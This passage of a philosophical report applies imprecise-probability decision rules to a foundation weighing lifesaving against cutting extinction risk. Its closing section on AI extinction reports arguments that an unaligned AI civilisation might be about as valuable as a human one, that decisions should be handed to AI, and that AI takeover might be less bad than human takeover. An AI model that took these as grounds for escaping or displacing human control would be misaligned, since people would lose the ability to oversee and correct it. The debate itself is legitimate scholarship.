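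Schervish and colleagues use three bets with the same structure. One pays 1 unit if some event happens, another pays 1 unit if it doesn't, and the third pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Whatever the probability, at least one of the risky bets is worth 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility excludes the safe bet. Maximality permits all three. Gamma-maximin requires the safe bet, because each risky bet could be worth as little as 0.25. Gamma-maximin would also require the foundation to save lives, the one option E-admissibility rules out.

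Mogensen thinks something similar could happen with his two charities. On some probability functions, granting wishes is better than distributing malaria nets because the nets increase the population and a larger population turns out badly. Paying for family planning should then be better still, since it acts directly on the problem. On other functions, the nets are worse than the wishes for other reasons, each with its own remedy. If some remedy beats granting wishes on each of these functions, E-admissibility forbids funding the wishes. But no single remedy need beat the wishes on every function, so maximality may still permit funding them.

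But he doubts that suitable remedies exist. Many programmes that looked sensible have done nothing or made things worse. A suitable remedy would need good evidence that it works and that it has no harmful side effects.

### What a longer menu can change

Under maximality, adding an option can also make an old one impermissible. Funding the cut and saving 20,000 people were both permissible. Suppose another charity now offers to save 40,000 people for the same money. This beats saving 20,000 on every probability function, so the foundation may no longer save the 20,000. It doesn't beat the cut at 0.7, so the foundation may still fund the cut.

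This violates expansion consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called condition β. It requires that if two options are both permissible on a menu, then after more options are added, either both are still permissible or neither is. Mogensen points out that maximality and E-admissibility both violate it.

The condition is compelling if "permissible" means "tied for best", because anything better than one of two equal options is better than the other. But the foundation's two options were unranked, so something better than one needn't be better than the other. The violation therefore seems to be an acceptable consequence of having unranked options, and only a weak objection to either rule.

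Under both rules, adding options can make a permissible option impermissible, but it can't make an impermissible one permissible, because whatever ruled that option out is still available. So if a comparison of only two options shows that the foundation may save 20,000 lives instead of cutting extinction risk, that verdict is provisional until someone has checked what else the money could buy. Mogensen accepts this about his own example. He conjectures that granting the wishes would still be permissible if the other charities that GiveWell ranks highly were included, because we know equally little about the long-run effects of all of them.

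### Splitting the budget

The foundation can also create new options by dividing its money. Let x be the share that goes to cutting extinction risk, with the rest going to the work against the worst futures. Assume that a quarter of the money buys a quarter of the effect and that the projects don't interfere with each other. In billions of lives, the split is worth

−2x + (1 − x) = 1 − 3x at a credence of 0.4, and

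4x − (1 − x) = 5x − 1 at a credence of 0.7.

Both values are positive if x is between one fifth and one third. At x = 1/4, both are +0.25, and because the value changes at a steady rate with the credence, the split is worth +0.25 at every credence in between. Spending a quarter of the budget on extinction risk and three quarters on the worst futures is therefore worth 250 million lives at any credence in the foundation's range, or 12,500 times as much as saving 20,000 people.

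Maximality now forbids saving the 20,000, because a single alternative is better on every function. It also forbids spending even a small part of the budget that way, since moving that part into the split would always do more good.

Combining the two projects is a hedge. On its own, the cut in extinction risk could be worth minus 2 billion lives, and the other project minus 1 billion. But at any credence where one does harm, the other does enough good to make up for it.

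### When the two rules agree

Once the foundation can split its budget, maximality and E-admissibility forbid the same options. This is an instance of a general theorem by Walley, which Schervish and colleagues reprove and extend. If every mixture of options is also an option, and the set of probability functions is closed and convex, then an option is maximal exactly when it is E-admissible. So if an option is not best under any probability function in the set, some mixture of options that are each best under at least one function has a higher expected value under all of them.

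In the running case, the cut in extinction risk and the work against the worst futures are both worth 250 million lives at a credence of 0.5125, so every split between them is too. Changing the shares changes only how steeply the split's value rises or falls with the credence. Saving lives has the same value at every credence, so the foundation picks the shares that make the split's value constant as well. The split is then worth 250 million lives more than saving lives across the whole range. If the value of the option to beat had risen or fallen with the credence, a different split would have matched its slope.

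A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. The foundation's range is convex because it includes every credence between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose instead that the foundation relies on two advisers, one at 0.4 and one at 0.7, and doesn't take any credence in between seriously. Neither adviser would then consider the one-quarter split best, because the pessimist would put everything into work on the worst futures and the optimist would put everything into cutting extinction risk. E-admissibility therefore forbids the split, while maximality permits it. Many philosophers hold that a representor should be convex, but Schervish and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial.

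The foundation's range is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary points, 0.4 and 0.7. Schervish and colleagues show that the theorem can fail for a set that isn't closed. Their example uses an option that would tie for best only at a boundary point that the set leaves out. They also show that the theorem holds for an open set if the options are mixtures of a finite list. These cases matter more to the mathematics than to a funder.

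For a funder, the important condition is that the options can be mixed. If the project on extinction risk needs at least 50 million dollars to do anything, x can't be between zero and one half. An even split is worth minus 500 million lives at a credence of 0.4, so it doesn't beat saving 20,000 people at every credence in the range, and maximality again permits saving the 20,000.

The foundation could still draw lots, with a one in four chance of funding the cut and a three in four chance of funding the other project. Before the draw, this has the same expected value as the split. Afterwards, the foundation is left with one project, which does worse than saving lives at some credences, and under maximality it could change its mind.

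### Choosing among the splits

Maximality rules out saving the 20,000 but doesn't require the hedge. Moving money from one of the large projects to the other always helps at some credences and hurts at others, so every split between them is permissible, including putting everything into the cut. Rules that pick an option disagree about how much it should get:

| Rule | Share of the budget for cutting extinction risk |
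|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 25% |
| Minimax regret | 62.5% |
| Midpoint of the range | 100% |

Because the cut's gains are so large at a credence of 0.7, minimax regret and the midpoint rule both select portfolios that are worse than doing nothing at a credence of 0.4.

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two recommendations. The author thinks consequentialists are rationally required to avoid a portfolio if another is at least as good on every plausible view and better on at least one. The second recommendation, to choose a portfolio that beats doing nothing on every plausible view, is mostly a personal preference. It gives doing nothing a special status, which is hard to justify for someone who cares only about how the world goes and not about their own part in it.

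The further advice also depends on whose portfolio we consider. Suppose other funders already spend 900 million dollars on cutting extinction risk. Even if the foundation puts all of its 100 million into work on the worst futures, 90 per cent of the combined spending still goes to extinction risk, and the combined portfolio does harm at a credence of 0.4. The foundation should use the one-quarter split if it wants its own spending to be safe, but put everything into work on the worst futures if it wants the combined spending to be as safe as possible. The case against saving the 20,000 doesn't depend on this choice, because the split beats that option by the same amount whatever other people fund.

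Robust satisficing, the norm of doing well enough across many scenarios, is another way to compare portfolios. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They started from 1,611 plausible settings of an economic model and looked for policies that never fell far short of the best available. The combination was preferable to the tax alone when severe climate damage and departures from classical economic assumptions about learning and returns to scale were each at least moderately probable.

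To apply the norm to imprecise credences, Mogensen and Thorstad score an option by the share of the representor on which its expected value is good enough. If we measure shares by the length of the foundation's range, the scores depend heavily on what counts as enough:

| Value that counts as good enough | Cut the risk | Worst futures | Save 20,000 | One-quarter split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 67% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
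| 100 million lives | 65% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 billion lives | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the bar at zero, saving 20,000 people scores as well as the split, although the split is worth 12,500 times as much on every function. Mogensen and Thorstad anticipate this problem and suggest that doing well enough on many functions could be a necessary condition for a rational choice, with a further test to remove options that others beat. With the bar at 1 billion, the foundation should put everything into the cut. So the norm favours the split only if the foundation has an independent reason for a bar between 20,000 and 250 million lives.

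They compare the norm to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The alternative is to choose the option that is best on the largest share of functions, as in an ordinary election. The cut in extinction risk would then win with 62.5 per cent of the range, against 37.5 per cent for work against the worst futures. But suppose the cut comes in two versions, one slightly better above a credence of 0.6 and the other slightly better below it. These would take about 33 and 29 per cent, and the work against the worst futures would win only because the two versions split the vote.

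A fixed bar for "good enough" avoids this problem, because both versions can clear it on the same function. Many policy analysts, such as Robalino and Lempert, instead define "good enough" by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this brings the problem back. A new option that does extremely well on some functions raises the standard on those functions, so it can make one existing option lose to another even if the new option doesn't win. Their objection is persuasive when the options are a list of projects, because how finely we divide a project into versions is largely arbitrary.

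### Whether the hedge holds

The split works because both projects' values depend on the credence in a good future, and as that credence rises, one project gains value while the other loses it. If the foundation knew only that the cut is worth between −2 and +4 billion lives and the other project between −1 and +1 billion, it couldn't rule out both worst cases occurring together. The same split could then be worth anywhere from −1.25 to +1.75 billion lives.

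A commenter on the hedging post made a related point about its main example, which combines projects for people in poverty, farmed animals and wild animals. If all the worst cases could happen together and the effects add up on one scale, a portfolio that never does harm must contain at least one project that never does harm by itself. A funder could support just that project. The post's author agreed about the example but described two projects, each worth between −1 and 2, where the value of one is always 1 minus the value of the other. Either could do harm alone, but together they are always worth 1. The author conceded that perfect cancellation is unrealistic and wondered whether the combined value of real pairs might at least be positive.

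Some pairs of interventions plausibly offset each other's side effects. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish. Running both could reduce consumption of each. Researchers can estimate these effects from sales.

Another commenter tried to hedge a donation that saves a child from malaria against the extra farmed animals that the child might eat. The commenter assumed, pessimistically, that one more person lives 60 years and keeps 10 animals on farms at any time, which makes 600 animal-years. The commenter then took an estimate that each dollar given to a cage-free egg campaign spares hens 10 hen-years in battery cages, and guessed that each of those hen-years does as much good as preventing a tenth of an animal-year on a farm. The offset would therefore cost $600, about a fifth of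 the cost of saving the life. This calculation depends on knowing that the second donation helps animals, and roughly how much. But the post's author replied that cage-free campaigns might do net harm, at least in the short term, because more hens die in cage-free systems. The commenter became less confident in the result, which also left out the long-run effects of a larger population.

In the running case, suppose the foundation is sure that work against the worst futures has effects in the stated direction but is unsure how large they are. If they are k times the stated size, the split is positive at a credence of 0.4 only if the ratio of money for the cut to money for the other project is less than k/2, and positive at 0.7 only if that ratio is more than k/4. One ratio can meet both conditions for every plausible k only if the largest plausible k is less than twice the smallest. The foundation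 would therefore need to know the relative size of the two projects' effects to within a factor of two, whereas the survey estimates of biological extinction risk in the biosecurity example differed by a factor of 40.

Side effects threaten the hedge even more. At a credence of 0.5, the cut in extinction risk is worth almost nothing, so the hedge relies entirely on the other project, which is worth 333 million lives. With G = B = 10¹⁶, a side effect that lowers the probability of a good future by one in 60 million would cancel that value. If the foundation can't exclude a side effect of that size, its representor contains a function on which saving 20,000 people is the best option. Both rules then permit that option again, however the foundation divides its money.

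So small an effect is hard to rule out. Limits on digital minds might provoke a backlash, or concentrate power in whichever agency enforces them. The hedging post mentions similar doubts about animal advocacy, which could reduce the risk of vast future suffering by widening people's moral concern, but could also increase that risk, for example through its links with environmentalism. The same doubts apply to AI projects. This is complex cluelessness again, so the foundation can't assume that the side effects cancel in expectation.

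The stipulated hedge therefore shows that some options can be impermissible even when the credence is a range. But to use it, the foundation would need to know far more about the side effects of its second project than it knows about the future itself. The post's author allows that a deeply uncertain funder may find no portfolio that is positive on every plausible view, and in that case would accept the funder continuing to look for one.

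## Checking later choices, small improvements and the value of waiting

The hedge in the last section worked because the foundation could choose both projects at once. Funders usually choose projects one after another and may learn something in between. Later generations will also make choices that affect whether survival turns out to be good. A decision rule that looks acceptable for a single choice can do badly over a series of them.

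### Two bets

Elga, who gave the toothpaste example, thinks this is a fatal problem for imprecise credences. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he describes two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A wins $15 if the day stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. You have to accept or refuse A before anyone offers you B, but you know from the start that you will be offered both. You get no news about the weather in between, and you care only about the money. Taking both bets gains you $5 whatever happens.

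Let p be your credence in rain. Bet A is then worth 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. With a precise credence, it makes sense to refuse A only if p is at least 0.6, and B only if p is at most 0.4, so you would never refuse both.

Now suppose your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8. A is worth anything from −$5 to +$12.50, and B anything from −$7.50 to +$10, so maximality permits you to refuse each of them. If you refuse both, you end up with nothing, although taking both would have given you a certain $5. E-admissibility permits the same refusals.

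Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Isaac Levi, who developed an early theory of imprecise probabilities, disagreed. He saw no obligation to use the same probability function for both choices.

The foundation can get into the same position by spending its 100 million dollars over two years. In year one, it can put 25 million into cutting extinction risk or save 5,000 people. In year two, it can put 75 million into work against the worst futures or save 15,000 people. With the figures from the last section, the choices have these values in lives:

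| Choice | At a credence of 0.4 | At a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the cut in year one | −500 million | +1 billion |
| Fund the work against the worst futures in year two | +750 million | −750 million |
| Fund both | +250 million | +250 million |
| Fund neither and save 20,000 people | +20,000 | +20,000 |

Maximality permits the foundation to save 5,000 people in year one and 15,000 in year two, but forbids this combination if the foundation must commit the whole budget on one day.

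### Whether a plan helps

An obvious remedy is to apply maximality to whole plans. At the start of year one, the plan to fund both projects is better on every function than the plan to fund neither, so maximality rules out the second plan.

But Elga doubts that a plan can bind anyone later. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a very wide range of credences in rain. In one situation she refuses Bet A and is then offered Bet B. In another she is only ever offered Bet B. Her possible gains and losses from B are the same in both situations, so he argues that she can't be rationally required to take it in one and free to refuse it in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Sally would have a reason to keep a plan if breaking it upset her, but by assumption it doesn't.

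Another remedy is to say that a series of acts can be irrational even if each act in it is rational. As Mogensen notes, supporters of maximality have to say this if they want to condemn the double refusal. Elga again objects that Sally would face different requirements in two situations that are alike in every respect she cares about.

One could also let the first choice change the foundation's beliefs, though that choice is no evidence about the long-term future. Declining the cut makes sense only at credences up to about 0.5, so perhaps declining it should narrow the foundation's range to between 0.4 and 0.5. Work against the worst futures has positive value throughout that narrower range, so the foundation would have to fund it in year two. Elga points out that, on this proposal, someone unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident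 of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket. Builes and colleagues allow people to narrow a range without new evidence, but this proposal would require them to, which is much harder to defend.

Elga seems right about year two. If the foundation has already declined the cut, it can no longer get the certain 250 million lives, and no remaining option is better on every function than saving 15,000 people. But a plan is still useful. A foundation that planned to fund both projects can do so without ever acting against its preferences. In year two it has no preference between the second project and saving 15,000 people, so it can use the plan to choose. A dieter has a harder time, because keeping to the plan means refusing a cake they now want.

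So maximality permits the bad series of choices but gives no one a reason to choose it. That is still a drawback, since one might want a theory of rationality to forbid the series. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can choose reasonably over time. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga hasn't established his claim.

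Even if Elga is right, the foundation has to work out which precise credence to adopt. The Effective Altruism Forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2026) relies on his paper to set aside the argument from unawareness, which holds that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to another. But Elga's thesis allows that several precise credences may be reasonable on the same evidence, and whether the cut does good by the foundation's lights could depend on which of them it adopts.

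Gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, does better with the two bets because it doesn't permit refusing both. Elga originally said it did, but corrected this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Someone who follows the rule can foresee that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain. If she refuses A, she will refuse B as well. So she accepts both and ends up with the $5. By the same reasoning, the foundation would fund both projects. But gamma-maximin has a different problem with later choices when the foundation can learn something before it decides.

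### Why small improvements change nothing

Adding a penny to one of two equal bets on a coin settles the choice between them, but preferences can be insensitive to small improvements, as with the bets on the restaurant. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who has no preference between A and B. This person prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A, but still has no preference between A+ and B.

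Under maximality, the foundation prefers saving 21,000 people to saving 20,000, but neither is better than the cut on every function. Adding 1,000 lives to the cut doesn't settle the choice either. Saving people now becomes the only permissible choice if 100 million dollars would save more than about 4 billion lives, which is 2.5 cents a life instead of 5,000 dollars. The cut would have to come with about 2 billion extra lives to beat saving 20,000 people at every credence.

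These thresholds stay large even if the range is much narrower. With an upper end of 0.51, the alternative would still have to save 200 million people. So in practice, better charities or cheaper malaria nets wouldn't help the foundation choose between saving lives and cutting extinction risk. They would matter a great deal once it had decided to save lives, because the different ways of doing that all have the same long-run effects, which in the running case are zero.

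This insensitivity can also lead the foundation to save fewer people by changing its mind. Suppose it has agreed to save 40,000 people. Maximality permits it to switch the money to the cut in extinction risk, and then to switch again to a charity that saves 20,000. It would then save 20,000 fewer people and gain nothing in return. To avoid this, the foundation has to remember what it has turned down and refuse to end up with something worse.

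Hare uses such preferences to raise a puzzle, which we can adapt to the foundation. A colleague tosses a fair coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes will contain a grant for the cut and which will contain a grant to save 20,000 people. She then adds money to the left-hand envelope to save another 1,000 people. Should the foundation choose that envelope?

There is a good argument that it should. Each envelope is equally likely to contain either grant, and the left one also saves 1,000 more people, so it is better on every function. But the foundation knows that if it looked inside, it would have no preference however the coin had landed, because it would be comparing either the cut against 21,000 lives or the cut plus 1,000 lives against 20,000. Hare shows how to extend standard decision theory to fit either answer. Under maximality, the foundation must choose the left envelope while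 both are sealed but may choose either once it has looked, so learning more removes its reason to choose the left one.

### Whether information can be unwelcome

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this can't happen to someone with precise credences who maximises expected value. Free information, meaning information that leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged, never lowers that person's expected value. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, one containing only black marbles and the other only white. A fair coin picks an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and you can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. The bet has an expected value of 1. If you can learn which urn the coin picked before you decide, you will bet only if it is the black one, which raises the expected value to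 1.5. The theorem holds because learning lets you choose the best act for each result, and the average of those best values can't be lower than the value of any one act chosen in advance.

Now suppose you know only that the two urns hold ten marbles each, and that ten of the twenty are black. Before you learn which urn the coin picked, your credence in black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1. Once you learn which urn it is, you still have no idea how many of its marbles are black, so your credence in black runs from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

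Under gamma-maximin, you would refuse the bet after learning the urn, since it could be worth −1. If you foresee this, you will value learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so you will pay any price below 1 to avoid learning. Bradley and Steele compare this foresight to that of Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he would do when he heard the sirens.

Something similar could happen with research on the future. Suppose the foundation's credence in a good future is exactly 0.52, and a free and reliable test would show whether software can be conscious. Both results are equally likely. Conscious software might fill the future with happy minds or with suffering ones, so the foundation can't tell which result would be good news. On some functions, a positive result raises the credence to 0.64 and a negative one lowers it to 0.40. On others it is the reverse, and the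 remaining functions fall in between. Either result will therefore widen the foundation's credence from 0.52 to a range of 0.40 to 0.64.

Without the test, the cut is worth about 400 million lives, and a foundation following any of the rules we have considered would fund it. After the test, the cut's value ranges from −2 billion to +2.8 billion lives, and a foundation following gamma-maximin would save 20,000 people instead. It would therefore have to refuse the test, and even pay to prevent it.

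Maximality permits taking the test or refusing it. On the function on which a positive result is the best news, taking the test is worth about 1.4 billion lives if the foundation later funds the cut after a positive result and saves lives after a negative one, and about minus 1 billion if it does the opposite. Maximality would permit either pattern, so the foundation can't predict which it will follow, and it can't say whether taking the test is better or worse than the 400 million it could get without the test.

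Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to avoid free information. For each probability function, maximality permits the later choices that are best by that function. By Good's theorem, learning and then making those choices is at least as good, by that function, as not learning. So refusing to learn can't be better than learning under every later choice the person might make. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. If so, anyone who accepts imprecise credences has to give up the principle that avoiding free information is always irrational, and accept the weaker principle that it is never required.

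Even the permission seems odd, because the foundation could take the test and ignore the result. Under maximality, it can decide beforehand to fund the cut whatever the test shows, and funding the cut will still be permissible afterwards. Under gamma-maximin, it would have to break its own rule to carry out that plan. I think this counts more in favour of maximality than the two bets count against it, since a foundation that follows maximality can avoid the bad result in both cases by planning ahead.

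### The option to stop later

According to the option-value argument, someone who can't tell whether the future will be good should favour survival for now, because extinction can't be undone. If humanity survives, later people will know more about whether their future is good and can choose extinction if it isn't.

To put this into the running case, let r be the probability that survivors of a bad future would recognise it and end it before it did much harm. Suppose also that they would never end a good future by mistake. Leaving out the small term for people alive now, and with good and bad futures equal in size at V, survival is worth

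pV − (1 − p)(1 − r)V.

This is positive if r is greater than (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). At a credence of 0.4, the threshold is one third. The foundation's other credences are higher and need a lower r, so if r is above one third on every function, the cut has positive value across the whole range. If r is another two millionths higher, the cut also beats saving 20,000 people, and maximality would then require choosing the cut. With r at one half, the cut is worth between 1 billion and 5.5 billion lives.

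The threshold depends on the simplifying assumptions. r would have to exceed 0.42 if survivors took so long to act that a fifth of the harm had already happened, 0.4 if they wrongly ended one good future in ten, or 0.93 if bad futures were ten times as large as good ones. If survivors could turn a bad future into a good one instead of ending it, r would only have to exceed one sixth.

The evaluator also has to avoid counting the same reason for optimism twice. Someone who is optimistic about the future because people tend to notice and fix their mistakes has already included many of those fixes in p, so only futures that would still be bad without a deliberate decision to stop should count towards r.

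### Who would be able to stop

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the main objection in its title. People in a dystopia are very unlikely to have both the ability and the motivation to reflect carefully and then shut it down. If they had both, the future would probably not have become so bad.

Suppose, for example, that half of all possible futures belong to societies that care about suffering and can act together, and half to societies that don't or can't. The first kind produces a good future 70 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, so the overall credence in a good future is 0.4. If the first kind always ends a bad future and the second never does, r is 0.25, because the first kind accounts for only a quarter of the bad futures. That is below the threshold, so the cut is worth minus 500 million lives.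 Setting r at one half, on the grounds that half of all societies would end a bad future, would wrongly value the cut at plus 1 billion.

The objection is stronger when bad futures are weighted by how much harm they contain. If survivors could end most of the mildly bad futures but none of the worst, they might prevent only a tenth of the total harm, and r should then be 0.1 for this purpose.

Still, the leaders of a bad future might not know that the programs they use can suffer, and might stop using them once they found out. The objection doesn't apply to a future like that. Factory farming is a less encouraging precedent, since many people know about it and continue to pay for it. The people who could stop it aren't the ones who suffer, and the same would probably be true of digital minds.

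The evidence therefore doesn't support a single value for r any more than it does for p. If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 at each credence in the foundation's range, the cut is worth between −1.4 billion and +5.5 billion lives. The option to stop improves the worst case by 600 million lives, but maximality still permits either choice. A supporter of the argument would have to rule out every function that gives an r below one third at a credence of 0.4. That looks difficult, because doubts about whether powerful people will care about others are a reason to lower both the credence and r.

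Even kind and well-organised survivors may be as unsure about the value of their own future as the foundation is now. Suppose they live among vast numbers of happy and suffering minds and can't say which matter more. If they follow maximality, they may carry on even if the future is bad. They will have more information by then, but as with the consciousness test, more information can widen the range.

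Irreversibility also counts against some kinds of survival, because a regime that nobody can overthrow is permanent, as extinction is. In his version of the argument, Bostrom wants to preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, which requires avoiding permanent dystopias as well as extinction.

That suggests the foundation should try to raise r directly. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, a project that raised r by one in a million would be worth 5.4 billion lives at a credence of 0.4 and 2.7 billion at 0.7. It would have positive value at every credence because it would help in bad futures and change nothing in good ones. As with the hedge, side effects could cancel this value. For example, stronger institutions for collective decisions could also help a future dictator keep control.

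## Applying the method to extinction risk from AI

### When something else inherits the future

So far, this report has assigned extinction a value of zero, on the assumption that no other civilisation would take humanity's place. An asteroid or an engineered pandemic would leave animals but no civilisation on Earth. But an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone might go on to build factories, spread to other stars and create new minds. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preventing such a catastrophe therefore means having a human civilisation instead of an AI one, whereas deflecting an asteroid means having a human civilisation instead of an empty universe.

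Let H be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, and A its expected value if AI kills everyone. If q is now the probability of extinction from AI, the future as a whole is worth (1 − q)H + qA. A project that lowers q by d therefore adds

d(H − A).

As before, q drops out. The earlier formula is the special case in which A is zero. (H includes the benefit to people now alive, which is again tiny beside the long-run terms.)

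Some extinctions involving AI would leave no lasting AI civilisation behind. Terrorists might use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone, including them. Or an AI might kill the people who keep its power stations running, then break down a few years later. If s is the probability that a lasting AI civilisation follows, and L is the value of that civilisation, then A = sL. For example, if s is 0.25 and L is four units, A is one unit.

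Humans need not make the decisions in a human-led future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned (roughly, they try to do what people want), coherent and well tested. Such a future belongs under H because humans would have survived and chosen it. The choice of whether to hand over has the same form as the foundation's, since both are between two futures of uncertain value.

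### Subtract first, then take the range

Suppose the foundation can spend its 100 million dollars on a project that lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one in a million. Its credence that a human-led future would be good still ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, so H ranges from −2 to +4, in units of 10¹⁵ lives. The project is worth a billion lives for each unit of H − A.

To find the project's value, the foundation also needs to know what each probability function implies about A. Here are two functions it might have:

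| Function | H | A | H − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pessimistic | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The project is worth 3 billion lives on the first function and 1 billion on the second. If these are the extremes, every function ranks the project above saving 20,000 people, so maximality requires the foundation to fund it. The foundation still doesn't know whether a human-led future would be good, only that an AI-led one would be worse.

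The most common mistake is to calculate the two ranges separately and then subtract one from the other. H runs from −2 to 4 and A from −3 to 1, so the difference seems to run from −2 − 1 = −3 to 4 − (−3) = 7. The project then appears to be worth between −3 billion and 7 billion lives, and maximality appears to permit either choice.

The error is easier to see with the weather. One forecaster expects 20 degrees in Leeds and 17 in Edinburgh. Another expects 14 in Leeds and 13 in Edinburgh. They disagree about how warm the day will be, but both think Leeds will be warmer. Subtracting one city's range from the other's would suggest that Edinburgh might be three degrees warmer, which neither forecaster expects, because that figure combines the second forecaster's temperature for Leeds with the first one's for Edinburgh.

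Being sure that human futures are good doesn't guarantee a verdict either. Suppose the foundation is more optimistic and its credence runs from 0.55 to 0.7, so that H is at least 1:

| Function | H | A | H − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about both | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Less optimistic about both | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Reducing the risk from asteroids by one in a million would be worth between 1 billion and 4 billion lives to this foundation. Reducing the risk from AI by the same amount would be worth between minus 2 billion and plus 2 billion lives, so maximality permits the foundation to save the 20,000 people instead.

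The pairings need a defence, though. If the foundation in the first table's example thinks that either view of humans could go with either view of AI, its representor also contains a function with H = −2 and A = 1, and the range from −3 to 7 is correct after all. Such a function isn't absurd. Someone might expect human-led futures to be bad because people will treat digital minds as tools, and an AI civilisation to treat those minds better because it consists of them. The foundation has to rule out this function to reach the favourable verdict.

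### Which doubts cancel

Some doubts about the human future also apply to the AI future, and these can cancel out when the two are compared. In population ethics, for example, raising the critical level by two points lowers both totals by two points per life. If the populations are equally large, H − A stays the same.

Doubts about whether software can be conscious may partly cancel as well, because most of the minds in a human-led future might also be digital. The doubts would then lower both H and the rating of AI-led futures, even though we know that humans are conscious.

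However, an uncertainty cancels only if it adds the same amount to both futures. Suppose an AI civilisation would be like a human one but half the size, so that A is half of H. The project is then worth half of H, or plus 2 billion lives at the top of the foundation's original range and minus 1 billion at the bottom. Whether the project is good again depends on whether the human future is good.

The table shows what several views of A imply for the project if H runs from −2 to 4. The last two columns are in billions of lives.

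| View of the AI-led future | A | Value of the project at H = −2 | Value of the project at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0 | −2 | +4 |
| Moderately good | 1 | −3 | +3 |
| Full of suffering | −3 | +1 | +7 |
| Half-sized version of the human future | H/2 | −1 | +2 |
| Always one unit worse than the human future | H − 1 | +1 | +1 |

### Worthless futures

The standard example of a worthless AI-led future is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Many people find this silly and expect our AI descendants to care about something more interesting. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks these people are picturing AI systems as our children. He thinks comparing AI systems to the companies we create is just as accurate. On that comparison, we might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads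 through the universe pursuing its own version of profit.

In his 2023 paper on human survival, Mogensen describes a related reason to prefer human control. Our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in places, but starting from them might still give the future its best chance of going well. If we die out, either nobody's values will guide what happens or some successor species' values will, and he finds neither prospect reassuring.

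If AI futures are worthless, A is zero and the value of the project is dH, the same as for a project to prevent an asteroid impact. People usually present worthless AI futures as a reason for alarm, and they are one if human futures are good. But a foundation that can't settle the sign of H gets no verdict on the project, even if it is certain that A is zero.

### Possibly good futures

The post's author thinks unaligned AI systems could create a very valuable civilisation. The argument is addressed to total utilitarians, who have no special reason to want the future to satisfy human preferences. They should favour alignment only if it increases total future welfare.

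One reason to think it would is that unaligned systems might not be conscious. The author replies that consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, though their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information in the relevant way whatever its goals. A machine that wants paperclips might enjoy making them, just as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch.

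Another reason is that aligned systems would share the human wish to create happy beings. The author doubts that this wish is strong. Few people are total utilitarians, and people breed conscious animals mostly for food. People also want to protect wild habitats, which a total utilitarian might prefer to fill with computers running happy minds. Because developers train AI systems largely on human writing, even an unaligned system would probably pick up many human ideas about what matters.

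According to the author, the number of conscious minds in either future will depend mainly on whether conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones. If so, this part of the total is about the same in H and A and cancels out.

The remaining welfare is created deliberately, and a small amount of deliberate effort could outweigh everything else. Suppose minds designed to be happy produce a thousand times as much value from the same resources as ordinary digital workers. A civilisation that devotes 1 per cent of its resources to them gets about ten times as much value from that 1 per cent as from the other 99. It would then matter a great deal whether a few humans, or any AIs, want to do this. So even if few people are total utilitarians, H and A may not be close.

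The author concludes that alignment work is plausibly about neutral from a total utilitarian perspective, and could turn out either good or bad. These verdicts differ, because if the work were neutral, the foundation should save the 20,000 people, whereas if the range for H − A includes positive and negative values, maximality permits either choice. The considerations on each side support such a range because they concern unrelated things, such as flatworms, nature reserves and labour costs.

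### Human tyrants and AI tyrants

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson 2025), a note published by the research organisation Forethought, makes a narrower comparison between an AI seizing control of the world and a person or small group doing so with AI's help. Davidson leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the note rough.

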